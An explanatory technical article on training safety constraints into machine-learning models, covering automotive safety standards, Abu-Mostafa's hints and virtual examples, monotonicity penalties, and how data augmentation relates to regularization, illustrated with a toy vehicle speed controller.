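# Training safety constraints into models with added examples, hints and penalty terms

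## What does it mean to train a safety constraint into a model?

A safety constraint is a rule about what a machine-learning model must never do on any input of a given kind. For example, a robot must not drive fast when an obstacle is close, and a chatbot must not explain how to make nerve gas, however the user words the request. In ordinary software, a programmer writes such a rule as code. A trained model has no line of code where the rule would go, so since the 1990s researchers have tried to teach models the rule through training. They add artificial examples that express the rule, or they add a penalty term to the training objective that grows when the model breaks it. What these methods can guarantee depends on the kind of model and on what exactly "the model obeys the rule" means.

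A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input x and computes an output f(x) that depends on the parameters. A simple example is f(x) = ax + b, where the parameters are a and b. A neural network chains many such functions together, with a nonlinear step between them, and may have billions of parameters. A training example is an input x paired with the output y that the developer wants for it. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones, for instance the squared difference (f(x) − y)² averaged over all the examples. Training is a search for parameter values that make the loss small. The developer therefore has to express whatever they want from the model in the loss or in the choice of function that the search starts from.

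A constraint consists of a set A of inputs, called the constraint region, and a set B of allowed outputs. A model f satisfies the constraint if f(x) lies in B for every x in A. A running example is the controller of a small vehicle. Its input is the distance to the nearest obstacle, on a scale from 0 (contact) to 1 (the limit of the sensor), and its output is a speed, with 1 as top speed. The constraint is that for x in [0, 0.2] the speed must not exceed 0.3. A controller that outputs 0 everywhere satisfies this constraint but never moves the vehicle, so satisfying the constraint is not enough for good driving.

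Some rules need a slightly more general form. In some, the allowed set shrinks as the obstacle gets nearer. Others compare the outputs for two images, such as "moving the pedestrian one pixel to the right must not change the answer". For these rules, the members of A are pairs of images.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who reports that the controller "keeps to the speed limit near obstacles" may mean any of the following:

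- On the training points: f(x) ≤ 0.3 at each of the finitely many distances in A that occur among the training examples.
- With high probability: if x comes at random from some distribution over A, then f(x) ≤ 0.3 except with probability at most ε.
- On the whole region: f(x) ≤ 0.3 for every x from 0 to 0.2.

Suppose the developer has added five examples, at distances 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, each with the speed 0.25. The developer can easily check whether the trained controller stays under 0.3 at those distances by evaluating f five times, but this doesn't show whether it stays under 0.3 at a distance in between, such as 0.12.

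To claim that the constraint holds with high probability, the developer needs to test the controller on fresh random inputs. If the controller breaks the rule on a share p of the inputs in A, then n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent once p is larger than about 3/n. A thousand clean tests therefore show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the violation rate is below 0.3 percent. A controller that makes ten decisions a second could still break the limit about once every half minute it spends near obstacles. The bound also applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the tests. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) makes both points about learned components in cars. It notes that an estimated error rate carries only a statistical guarantee, and that even a correct estimate may differ from the error rate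 on the road. It adds that dangerous situations are often rare, so a data set can represent traffic faithfully and still contain very few of them.

Testing individual distances cannot establish the claim about the whole region, because there are infinitely many of them. Proving it requires an argument about the function itself. For example, if the controller's speed never falls as the distance grows, a single check at x = 0.2 covers every smaller distance. A guarantee is a proof of this kind, and it covers the whole region unless it is stated with a probability.

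Ordinary accuracy does not prove that a model satisfies the constraint. Suppose the ideal speed at distance x is simply x, and a trained controller matches it exactly except between 0.100 and 0.101, where it outputs 0.9, three times the limit. If distances are spread evenly over [0, 1], its mean squared error is 0.8² × 0.001, or about 0.0006, which most developers would consider good. A test on a thousand random distances misses the fault 37 percent of the time. Accuracy is an average over inputs, but the constraint must hold for even the worst input in the region, so a violation of any size can have little effect on accuracy if it occupies a narrow enough interval. Testing more random distances narrows the intervals in which a violation is likely to go undetected, but does not rule one out.

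### Soft and hard constraints

Data can also pull directly against the rule. Suppose the training data come from human drivers, and one of them passed an obstacle at distance 0.15 with speed 0.5. Accuracy on that example now requires a violation. The developer might add a penalty term, λ times the squared overshoot, where λ is a weight of the developer's choosing. If s is the controller's speed at that distance and training can adjust it freely, the loss there is

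(s − 0.5)² + λ(s − 0.3)² for s above 0.3,

and it is smallest at s = (0.5 + 0.3λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the controller settles at 0.4, with λ = 9 at 0.32, with λ = 99 at 0.302. No finite weight brings it down to 0.3. (A penalty proportional to the overshoot itself, without the square, does reach 0.3 once λ is at least 0.4, though only at distances where the developer applies it.)

This is a soft constraint, which training encourages but may trade against accuracy. A hard constraint is one the trained model must never violate, whatever the data look like. The crudest way to impose one here is to add a line of code after the model that replaces any speed above 0.3 with 0.3 whenever x ≤ 0.2. The terms "soft" and "hard" describe whether the constraint can be sacrificed when it conflicts with accuracy, not whether anyone has proved that it holds. A soft constraint may hold on the whole region, but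 we need a proof to know that it does.

Developers can apply a safety constraint in four main ways. They can add virtual examples, which are training examples made from the rule instead of from observation (the older literature calls such a rule a hint). They can add a penalty term to the loss. They can choose a model structure that satisfies the constraint at every parameter setting. Or they can leave the model as it is and check its outputs at run time. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a run-time check on a learned model that estimates a battery's charge. A simple monitor without any machine learning reads the battery's voltage and temperature, and it can block the model's output before an error ends in thermal runaway, the self-heating that sets batteries on fire. According to the paper, the monitor must be able to step in for every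 way the learned model can fail; otherwise the learned model must itself meet some of the safety requirements.

### Why engineers want the rule inside the training

Training is unnecessary for the toy controller, since the one-line cap on speed fully enforces the constraint. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, would also reject training here. They checked whether each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, still makes sense for a trained component. Under one requirement they added, which applies at the very start, developers must program a safety requirement if ordinary programming can implement it acceptably. Developers would have to program "Detect obstacles within 10 meters", because laser and radar sensors with suitable signal processing can do it, but they could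 not program "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", because nobody can write down the full set of conditions that make something a pedestrian.

That is a problem for a safety engineer, because ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification at each stage of development, so that an assessor can trace a hazard to the code that prevents it. Salay and Czarnecki counted how many of the standard's recommended methods remain usable, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable, even if humans can read the model's inner workings. With a specification but an unreadable model, 97 percent of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26 percent of the verification methods do. In their view, a specification is valuable for safety because it covers a possibly infinite set of cases. They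 argue that a training set cannot replace it, because a training set is finite and perhaps unrepresentative.

Salay and Czarnecki's solution is the partial specification, a formal condition that every input and output of the model must meet, though it leaves many outputs open. They give two examples for pedestrians. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is a pedestrian, and an object 8 feet tall or taller is not. As constraints, these require the model to output "yes" for every image of the first kind of object and "no" for every image of the second. The "yes" rule prevents the model from missing people, which is the more frightening error, and the "no" rule prevents false alarms. Both rules are somewhat approximate, since they hold only "with high likelyhood" and the 2017 paper set the height limit at 9 feet.

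The height rule may also be enforceable at run time, and Salay and Czarnecki sketch a programmed fallback that treats anything under 8 feet as a pedestrian when the learned detector is unsure. The rule about arms and legs is harder to enforce this way, because a camera delivers pixels, and finding an arm among them requires another component that is just as hard to specify as the pedestrian detector. They call this the grounding problem. Training avoids part of this problem, because whoever renders an artificial street scene knows what is in it. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose synthesizing images that meet the sufficient conditions as positive examples, and images that break the necessary ones as negative examples. They would also make new images from existing ones, for instance by adding snow to a photograph and keeping its label.

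They then require developers to write down the strongest partial specification they can find and to incorporate it into the training procedure "to the extent possible". The ideal is a model that satisfies the specification by construction, and they rated a model type with the property built in as the most effective way to ensure a partial specification, but in 2018 they judged research on this to be in its infancy. They also list training among the ways to ensure that the model conforms, but their example is a loss term that will "guide" learning, which is weaker than ensuring conformance. A developer who follows the requirement exactly will therefore have documented an effort to build in the specification, but the result is a soft constraint.

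### What the 2024 standard asks for

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification for AI in cars known as ISO/PAS 8800. It extends ISO 26262 to AI components but is less prescriptive than Salay and Czarnecki were. According to its introduction, applications vary too much and the field moves too fast for detailed requirements on process or product. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, a reasoned case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

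In a worked example published by the British standards body BSI, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) applies the standard to a traffic-sign detector. The requirements he lists include defining "sufficient measures" to ensure that the component fulfils its safety requirements, and being able to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. None of them requires developers to build partial specifications into training, although Hawkins does not cover the whole standard. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists data augmentation, redundancy and robustness testing among the measures that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends.

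In Hawkins's example, though, developers add data to make the sample more complete and no longer to express a rule for every input. His main safety requirement is that the detector finds a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one stands within 80 meters. He turns this and two further requirements into a minimum average precision of 0.90, which must hold across stated grades of rain, fog and glare. The data set has too few images with heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. Even the formal verification tool in his example gives evidence about an average, namely that precision stays at 0.9 up to a certain level of haze.

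Others who work with the standard write their requirements the same way. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) requires a module that decides whether a car is on a road suited to hands-off driving to be right at least 99 percent of the time. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard assumes that someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into target metrics such as error rates and probabilities. These requirements call for a model to be right with high probability. That seems reasonable for a sign detector, because the car sees each sign in many frames and one miss rarely matters.

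It is harder to accept when a single violation is itself an accident. Abbaspour and colleagues mention a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometers. Showing through testing that a car meets this target takes about 3 million kilometers of driving without an event, on roads like those the car will meet later. Retraining produces a different function, so the earlier test kilometers do not strictly apply, and under the standard the modified system must be approved again before it returns to the road. ISO has had the standard marked for revision since February 2026, but in March it abandoned the proposal for a new part on general requirements.

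## How are hints turned into training examples?

In *A Method for Learning from Hints* (1993), Yaser Abu-Mostafa, an electrical engineer and computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), showed how to turn almost any known property of a function into training examples. This was a general way to build partial specifications into training, 25 years before Salay and Czarnecki told developers of automotive software to do so in 2018. Abu-Mostafa wanted models to learn more from scarce data and was not aiming at safety. He and his Caltech colleagues tried the method on exchange rates, credit cards and blood tests.

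The target function, f, is the function that a model should learn, and g is the model's current approximation to it. A hint, in Abu-Mostafa's sense, is a property that developers know f to have, independently of the training examples. A property qualifies if it can be tested on any function and f passes the test. For example, a function h is odd if h(−x) = −h(x) for every x, so x³ passes the test for oddness and x² fails it. Formally, a hint is the set of all functions that pass its test, including f.

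The word "hint" has two other meanings in machine learning. In knowledge distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a large one, a hint is the output of a middle layer of the large network, which the small network learns to reproduce. In research on reasoning models, a hint is text in the prompt that points toward an answer.

Abu-Mostafa offers his method of turning hints into examples for cases where developers can't build the property into the model. When they can, he writes, "the full benefit of the hint is realized". They can easily build in oddness by taking any network h and using g(x) = (h(x) − h(−x))/2 as the model, which is odd whatever the parameters of h are. They can also normalize the input, for instance by centering every handwritten digit in the image before it reaches the network. *Invariance Hints and the VC Dimension* (1992), a Caltech technical report, likewise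 notes that developers can build a network that necessarily ignores any explicit transformation of the input that leaves f unchanged. Abu-Mostafa also wanted developers to be able to use many hints of different kinds in one training run, including the simplest observations about f.

### From a property to an error measure

The developer first chooses a way to generate examples of the hint. For oddness, an example is a single input x together with the statement that f(−x) = −f(x) at that x. The developer then chooses a measure e of how badly g disagrees with the example, such as e = (g(x) + g(−x))². If g(0.5) = 0.7 and g(−0.5) = −0.4, the error is 0.3², or 0.09. The training algorithm runs the network on both inputs and adjusts the parameters to reduce this error, just as it would for an ordinary training example.

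The average of e over all examples of the hint, weighted by how often the generator produces them, measures how far g is from satisfying the hint as a whole. Abu-Mostafa calls this average E₁ for the first hint, E₂ for the second and so on. He requires only that each average be zero when g is a perfect copy of f.

Most properties that developers are likely to know fit one of a few patterns:

| Hint | What it asserts | Error on one example |
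|---|---|---|
| Invariance | f(x) = f(x′) for certain pairs | (g(x) − g(x′))² |
| Monotonicity | f(x) ≤ f(x′) for certain pairs | (g(x) − g(x′))² if g(x) > g(x′), otherwise 0 |
| Approximation | f(x) lies between known bounds a and b, which may depend on x | (g(x) − a)² below a, (g(x) − b)² above b, otherwise 0 |
| Binary | f(x) is 0 or 1 | g(x)(1 − g(x)), with g(x) between 0 and 1 |
| Training data | f(xₙ) = yₙ for the observed pairs | (g(xₙ) − yₙ)² |

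An example of an invariance hint is that shifting a picture by a few pixels doesn't change the object in it. An example of a monotonicity hint, for a bank, is that a higher salary never lowers the right credit line if all else is equal. The binary hint is useful when a network can output any number between 0 and 1 but the true answer is always yes or no. Its error is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 and zero at outputs of 0 and 1, so it pushes the output toward 0 or 1, though possibly toward the wrong one.

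The last row of the table is central to the method. Abu-Mostafa treats the training data as one more hint, H₀, that f takes certain values at certain points. The training algorithm therefore needs no separate procedure for rules. It receives batches of examples and reduces the error on each batch, whether the batch came from observation or from a rule.

Developers can make most hint examples without knowing the value of f. The oddness error uses only g(x) and g(−x), so x can be an input that nobody has observed. Abu-Mostafa's *Financial Applications of Learning from Hints* (1995) calls such examples virtual examples and distinguishes them from duplicate examples, which developers make by applying the hint to real data. If they have observed that f(0.5) = 0.7, oddness implies that f(−0.5) = −0.7. Duplicate examples work with ordinary training software, but each has to start from an observation.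 Developers can generate as many virtual examples as computing time allows.

### The speed cap as an approximation hint

The vehicle controller's speed limit fits the approximation pattern because the right speed lies between 0 and 0.3 for every distance x in [0, 0.2]. Each virtual example is a distance from [0, 0.2]. If the controller outputs speed g(x) at that distance, the error is (g(x) − 0.3)² when g(x) is above 0.3, g(x)² when it is negative, and zero otherwise. For example, a speed of 0.5 at distance 0.12 gives an error of 0.04.

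An approximation hint expresses the rule more faithfully than ordinary labeled examples do. Suppose the developer instead adds examples near the obstacle that are all labeled 0.25. A controller that slows to 0.1 obeys the limit and would get no error from the approximation hint, but it gets an error of 0.15², or 0.0225, on each of these examples. Training would therefore push it to drive faster near obstacles.

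The hint's error is still an average, so a narrow violation may barely change it, just as it may barely change ordinary accuracy. For the controller that drives at 0.9 between distances 0.100 and 0.101, the hint's error is only 0.0018 if the virtual examples are spread evenly over [0, 0.2]. An average of exactly zero would guarantee that a controller whose speed changes continuously with distance never violates the hint, because a violation at one distance would extend to nearby distances and raise the average. But training estimates the average from a finite number of examples, so the true average can be above zero even when the estimate is zero.

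The cap also doesn't always fit the definition of a hint, which is a known fact about the target function f. *How Hints Affect Learning* (Abu-Mostafa, 1994), a report to the US Air Force's research office, contrasts hints with regularization, a common remedy for scarce data that restricts a model to simpler functions. Regularization may accidentally rule out f, but hints cannot, since f satisfies them all by definition, so developers can add as many as they like without that risk. But if the controller learns from human drivers who sometimes break the speed limit, then f breaks it too. The cap is then a demand on the model rather than a fact about f, and enforcing it rules out f. Many safety constraints are like this, because developers write them to stop a model from copying something in its data.

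### Which hint to train on next

Ideally, training would reduce all the errors E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on to zero. Abu-Mostafa expected this to happen rarely, either because no parameters satisfy all the hints at once or because the search doesn't find them. Developers must then make the errors as small as possible without letting the model learn one hint at the expense of another. Abu-Mostafa balances the hints with a schedule, in which the algorithm repeatedly picks a hint, requests a batch of examples of it, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on that batch. A hint that gets more examples has more influence on training, much as if its error had a larger coefficient in the loss.

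Suppose the vehicle controller has an error of 0.040 on the driving data, 0.002 on the speed cap and 0.010 on a monotonicity hint that speed never falls as distance grows. The schedules treat it as follows:

- Simple rotation takes a batch of data, a batch for the cap, a batch for monotonicity, and starts over.
- Weighted rotation visits some hints more often, for instance the cap three times for every visit to the others.
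- Maximum error always picks the hint with the largest current error. Here it trains on the data until that error falls below 0.010, and ignores the cap for a long time.
- Maximum weighted error multiplies each error by a weight first. With weights of 1, 30 and 1, the three numbers become 0.040, 0.060 and 0.010, and the cap comes first.

Abu-Mostafa's most ambitious schedule, adaptive minimization, takes into account that errors on different hints are often correlated, so training on one hint may reduce the error on another. It needs a formula that estimates E, the model's true error on f, from the errors on the hints. The algorithm computes the estimate with each hint left out in turn, then trains on the hint whose omission gives the lowest value, because that hint contributes most to the estimated error. Cataltepe's Caltech master's thesis, *The Scheduling Problem in Learning From Hints*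 (1994), shows that this reduces to maximum weighted error if the formula is a weighted sum. In the example, the sum is 0.110. Omitting the data leaves 0.070, omitting monotonicity leaves 0.100 and omitting the cap leaves 0.050, so the algorithm again trains on the cap first.

The hard part is finding the formula. Cataltepe derived one for targets that take only the values 0 and 1 and are invariant under some transformation. Let n(x) be the size of the model's error at x, with mean μ and variance σ². The true mean squared error is then μ² + σ². The correct answers for an invariant pair x and x′ are the same, so the squared difference between the model's two outputs is (n(x) − n(x′))². This averages 2σ² if the two errors are independent, so half the average squared difference estimates σ² without any labels. The training data give an estimate of μ.

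Cataltepe computed this estimate while training small networks, and it often followed the true error well. With only ten training examples, it could fail completely. In one such run, the errors on the data and on both invariance hints fell while the true error rose. She attributes this to the hints and data together containing too little information for the network to generalize. Training on the invariance also undermines the independence assumption, because a network that has learned to treat x and x′ alike makes the same mistake on both. Its disagreement then falls to zero however wrong it is.

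Cataltepe's comparison of the schedules was inconclusive. The target function depended on whether the absolute value of the sum of the inputs passed a threshold, so reversing every sign or moving the inputs around in a circle left the answer unchanged. Training sets had between 10 and 80 examples. Hints generally reduced the error on new inputs, except with the smallest training set, but all the schedules that used hints gave similar results. Cataltepe had expected the maximum-error schedule to do better than rotation, but it did not. She suspected that the weights were wrong or that training had got stuck. Too much emphasis on the hints could also do harm, and in one run it made the error on new inputs oscillate.

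Cataltepe also considered treating the hints as hard constraints, by minimizing the error on the data subject to E₁ = E₂ = … = 0. She decided against it, partly because such constraints are often impossible to maintain during training, and partly because they may restrict the model so much that it can no longer represent f. She would accept some error on the hints if the model then did better on new inputs, which is sensible when the hints are meant to improve accuracy but is a poor default for a safety constraint.

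### Doubling the return on currency trades

Abu-Mostafa's main demonstration was in foreign exchange, where recent prices determine very little of tomorrow's movement. A good forecaster is therefore right only slightly more than half the time and is hard to tell from a lucky one. If 1,000 people flip a coin every day for 100 days to predict whether the dollar will rise, about 28 will be right on 60 days or more. More data would help, but markets change, and old prices may reflect patterns that no longer hold.

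His hint was that price patterns mean the same thing for both currencies, so if a pattern in the price of the dollar in German marks means that the dollar will rise, the same pattern in the price of the mark in dollars means that the mark will rise. Swapping the currencies reverses the sign of every logarithmic price, so the hint means that the forecast is an odd function of the price history.

Abu-Mostafa trained networks to trade the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and the Swiss franc, using only the closing prices of the previous 21 days as inputs. He did more than 150 runs per currency, each with 500 days for training and the following 253 for testing. The tests covered April 1988 to November 1990. The hint raised the networks' annual return after transaction costs from roughly 5 percent to roughly 10 percent, and it helped in all four markets.

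Any restriction on a network can improve its results on new data by making it less able to fit noise. Abu-Mostafa therefore ran two checks on whether the content of the symmetry hint mattered. In the first, he kept the inputs of the hint examples but gave them random target outputs, and the networks did about as well as with no hint. In the second, he replaced the hint with its opposite, and the networks did worse than with no hint. These results are good evidence that the content mattered. Their statistical significance is less certain, because he calculated the error bars as if the runs were independent, but all of them used the same four price histories over 32 months.

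The experiment reports how much money the networks made but not how closely they obeyed the symmetry, which is the most important measurement for a safety engineer. Abu-Mostafa also says that the ultimate test of whether the hint is valid is its effect on performance. That test doesn't suit a safety constraint, which has to hold even when it doesn't improve performance.

### Monotonicity in credit and medical data

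Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, measured how well their networks obeyed the hint on two small public data sets. One contained 666 usable credit card applications, and the task was to predict default from six numerical features. The other contained 345 patients, and the task was to predict how many alcoholic drinks a patient had per day from five blood tests. The hint was that the right answer only rises or only falls as each feature increases, though the authors could not know this for certain. The bank had kept the meaning of its features confidential, so the authors assumed they were quantities like salary and debt. For both tasks, they took the direction of each effect from a linear model trained on the same data.

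For each feature they generated 500 pairs of virtual inputs that differed in that feature alone. The training objective combined the error on the data with the average monotonicity error, multiplied by a weight of 5,000. They chose this weight "somewhat arbitrarily" as a high value and did not tune it. They then measured the monotonicity error on 100 fresh pairs per feature. All results are averages over 200 random splits of the data into training and test sets:

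| Model | Credit: wrong predictions | Credit: monotonicity error | Drinks: mean squared error | Drinks: monotonicity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 23.7% | – | 0.873 | – |
| Network | 24.6% | 0.005115 | 0.920 | 0.004967 |
| Network, training stopped early | 23.4% | – | 0.871 | – |
| Network with hints | 21.8% | 0.000020 | 0.830 | 0.000002 |

On the drinks task, a model that predicts the average for everyone would score 1.0. The plain network fitted its training data best and did worst on new cases. Stopping its training when it did best on a held-out set only brought it level with the linear model. The hints gave a modest further gain on both tasks, which the authors report as statistically significant. As the plain network trained on the credit data, its monotonicity error grew along with its error on new cases. This fits the authors' view that much of the overfitting consisted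 of non-monotonic bends in the function, which the hint ruled out.

On fresh pairs outside the training set, the monotonicity error fell about 250-fold on the credit task and 2,500-fold on the drinks task, which is impressive for a penalty with an untuned weight. The error was still above zero, and an average this small can include large violations. If the credit network broke the rule on one pair in a thousand, an average of 0.000020 would allow a typical violation of 0.14, meaning that a raise in salary could increase an applicant's predicted risk of default by 14 percentage points. The fresh pairs also came from the same distribution as the training pairs, a bell curve fitted to the applicants in the data, so they provide little evidence about unusual applicants.

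Sill and Abu-Mostafa treated monotonicity as a soft constraint. They started from the belief that the best network is "probably approximately monotonic" and assigned a network exponentially lower probability as its monotonicity error grows. They noted that the hint may be worth using even if the true function is only roughly monotonic. Sill later described the method as enforcing monotonicity approximately.

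### What a hint is worth

Abu-Mostafa's *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) separates the question of whether the examples contain enough information to determine a function from the question of whether there is a fast way to construct the function from them. A hint can help with either. It has information value if it reduces the number of examples that the model needs, and complexity value if it makes the search for the function faster. Abu-Mostafa's review *Hints* (1995) contrasts the two. If a thousand examples already determine the function f, telling the algorithm that f is odd adds no information, but it may still save computing time by narrowing the search.

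The information value has a precise link to the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which measures how flexible a model is. For a model that answers yes or no, it is the largest number of inputs for which the model can produce every possible combination of answers by changing its parameters. A more flexible model has more functions that fit a given set of examples by accident, and the number of examples needed for reliable learning grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

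Suppose the vehicle's controller outputs only "stop" or "go" and switches between them, in either direction, at one adjustable distance. It can produce all four combinations of outputs for two distances, near and far, but not every combination for three, because "stop, go, stop" would take two switches. Its VC dimension is therefore 2. A hint can add the requirement that if the controller outputs "go" at one distance, it also outputs "go" at every larger one. This rules out "go" near and "stop" far, so the VC dimension falls to 1, and the controller needs about half as many examples of good driving.

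This benefit assumes that the model obeys the hint. If the developer teaches the hint through virtual examples, the model needs enough of them to learn it. *Hints and the VC Dimension* (Abu-Mostafa, 1993) defines a separate VC dimension for the hint and uses it to estimate how many examples a model needs to "absorb" the hint. The reasoning carries over from ordinary learning. The model either violates the hint on a given virtual example or does not, and the hint's VC dimension d measures how flexibly the model can vary this outcome across examples.

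This kind of theory can bound how often a model violates a safety constraint. If the model satisfies the constraint on N randomly generated virtual examples that it trained on, then with high confidence its violation rate on new examples from the same generator is at most about d/N times a logarithmic factor. Proving a given violation rate this way takes roughly d times as many examples as proving it with fresh tests of a finished controller, and for a neural network d may be in the millions. Virtual examples are easy to generate, so a developer can keep adding them to lower the bound, though it never reaches zero for any finite N.

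### Virtual examples after the hint papers

The technique stayed in use after the word "hint" became less common. *Incorporating prior information in machine learning by creating virtual examples* (Niyogi, Girosi and Poggio, 1998) names it after the examples and leaves "hint" out of the title. Developers who rotate, crop or recolor training images today call it data augmentation, although *Generative Hints* (2025) uses the older word again.

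Most of these methods produce duplicate examples in Abu-Mostafa's sense. Salay and Czarnecki, for example, propose adding snow to a photograph and keeping the label that a person gave the original. Because the added examples already have labels, the training software needs no new error measure, which makes the method easy to use. Each added example is also made from an existing street photograph, so the snowy images show only pedestrians who were already in the data.

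## When does adding examples amount to adding a penalty term?

Adding examples of a rule and adding a penalty for breaking it are largely two ways of computing the same training objective. The match is exact in some cases and holds only for small changes to the inputs in others. A limit on what penalties can achieve therefore usually applies to these examples too.

### More examples or a larger weight

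Abu-Mostafa described the simplest exact case. A standard way to reduce several errors is to minimize a weighted sum, a₀E₀ + a₁E₁ + a₂E₂ and so on, where E₀ is the error on the data and the others are the errors on the hints. The algorithm has to estimate the hint errors from a sample. If a batch contains Nₘ examples of hint m, their errors add up to about NₘEₘ. So if the numbers Nₘ are proportional to the weights aₘ, the batch's total error estimates the weighted sum, up to a constant factor.

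Suppose the developer of the vehicle controller wants the speed cap to count three times as much as the driving data. They can take 100 examples of each and triple the errors on the cap examples, or take 100 driving examples and 300 cap examples. Both batches have the same expected total error. The larger batch takes twice the computing time, but the variance of the cap's contribution is a third as large.

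If each hint's examples come in separate batches, adding examples amounts to adding a penalty term only if the training steps are also small and proportional to the gradient. Many current optimizers, such as Adam, rescale their steps, so three batches of a hint may not have three times the effect of one.

### Noise on the inputs

Showing that labeled examples amount to a penalty term takes a little more work, because they have no separate error measure for the rule. For example, a developer might add copies of each training input with small random disturbances and keep the label. The rule here is that a small change in the input shouldn't change the output.

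For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, the effect is exact. Let r = f(x) − y be the error on the original example, and let ε be the noise, with independent components of mean zero and variance s². The error on the noisy copy is r + w·ε, and its average square is

r² + 2r × average(w·ε) + average((w·ε)²) = r² + s²‖w‖².

The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. In the last term, the products of different noise components also average to zero, which leaves s² times the squared length of the weight vector. This holds for noise of any size. For a model with a single input, two copies of each example, at x − s and x + s, are enough to give the exact result. Statisticians call regression with this penalty ridge regression.

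The penalty enforces only the rule that the noisy examples express, and it can make the controller break another rule. Suppose the ideal speed equals the distance x, the distances are spread evenly over [0, 1], and the controller is a straight line. Noise with s = 0.3 reduces the line's slope from 1 to 0.48. At distance 0.2 the controller sets a speed of 0.36, above the limit of 0.3, although every label near the obstacle was within the limit.

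Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what happens in a neural network, where the output curves. For one input, he approximates f(x + ε) by f(x) + εf′(x) + ½ε²f″(x), where f′ is the slope and f″ the curvature. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives

(f(x) − y)² + s²f′(x)² + s²(f(x) − y)f″(x) + higher-order terms.

Bishop drops the higher-order terms, which is reasonable only if the noise is small compared with the distance over which the network bends. He also drops the curvature term, because at the minimum, a flexible network trained on plenty of data outputs the average label for each input, up to an amount of order s². The factor f(x) − y then nearly averages out, even if individual errors are large, and the curvature term shrinks to order s⁴. This leaves a penalty of s² times the squared slope, which is exact for a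 linear model.

The result applies at the minimum, where training ends, because the two objectives can differ elsewhere. It also may not hold when there are sharp bends. If the controller's speed spikes between two training distances, the slope at those distances may not change at all. The slope penalty is then unaffected by the spike, but a noisy copy could fall within it.

### Transformed copies and Tangent Prop

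Developers more often want a model to ignore a particular change, such as a small rotation of an image. Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, compared labeled copies with a penalty for this case. If x′ is the transformed copy of x, then

(f(x′) − y)² = (f(x) − y)² + (f(x′) − f(x))² + 2(f(x) − y)(f(x′) − f(x)).

The first term on the right is the ordinary error, and the next is Abu-Mostafa's error for an invariance hint. Because of the last term, training on labeled copies differs from adding the hint's error as a penalty. Suppose a pedestrian detector outputs 0.8 for a street photograph whose label is 1, and 1.0 for a snowy copy. The labeled copy has an error of zero because its output matches the label, but the invariance hint has an error of 0.04 because that error is the squared difference between the two outputs.

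Leen shows that the last term averages to zero if the model already ignores the transformation, or if it outputs the average label for every original input. The term is also close to zero at the minimum when the transformations are small and the network is flexible. Bishop's result is the special case in which the transformation is a random shift of the input. The variance of the transformations then acts as the penalty weight. A developer can't raise that weight indefinitely by using larger transformations, because the approximation holds only for small ones.

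Simard, Victorri and colleagues had already replaced the copies with a direct penalty in *Tangent Prop* in the early 1990s. To make a network ignore rotation, they rotate an image by a tiny angle, subtract the original pixel by pixel, and divide by the angle. The resulting tangent vector gives the rate at which each pixel changes as the image turns. They then penalize the squared rate of change of the network's output along that vector. This discourages the output from changing only along the chosen transformation, whereas Bishop's penalty discourages change in every direction, including those that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

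In a toy problem with one input, Tangent Prop settled after 1,300 passes through the training set, while training on distorted copies took 8,000. Simard and colleagues attribute the difference to the copies being so similar to the originals that each adds little information. Developers can also strengthen Tangent Prop's penalty by raising its weight, without distorting the images further. The penalty covers only small transformations, which suits digits because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

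### Turning a logical rule into a penalty

Many safety rules contain "if", "and" or "or", and training needs a number that falls as the model gets closer to obeying them. A differentiable logic, as Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, define it, is a language for writing rules together with a translation of each rule into a loss function. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, use this translation:

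- "t ≤ u" becomes max(t − u, 0), the amount by which t exceeds u.
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses.
- "A or B" becomes their product, which is zero if either loss is.
- "Not" disappears through rewriting, so "not (t ≤ u)" becomes "u < t".

The loss for a strict inequality u < t is max(u − t, 0), plus a constant ξ if u = t.

The speed rule says that if x ≤ 0.2, then f(x) ≤ 0.3. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the rule becomes "0.2 < x, or f(x) ≤ 0.3". Its loss is

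(max(0.2 − x, 0) + ξ if x = 0.2) × max(f(x) − 0.3, 0).

Fischer and colleagues prove that such a loss is zero exactly when the rule holds at the input in question. Without the term ξ, the loss would be zero at distance 0.2 whatever the speed. When the rule is broken, the size of the loss can be arbitrary. A speed of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.016 at distance 0.12 but only 0.002 at distance 0.19, although the rule forbids both equally. A developer can avoid this by drawing distances only from [0, 0.2] and keeping only the second factor. The size of the loss also depends on how the rule is worded, since stating a rule twice, joined by "and", doubles its loss.

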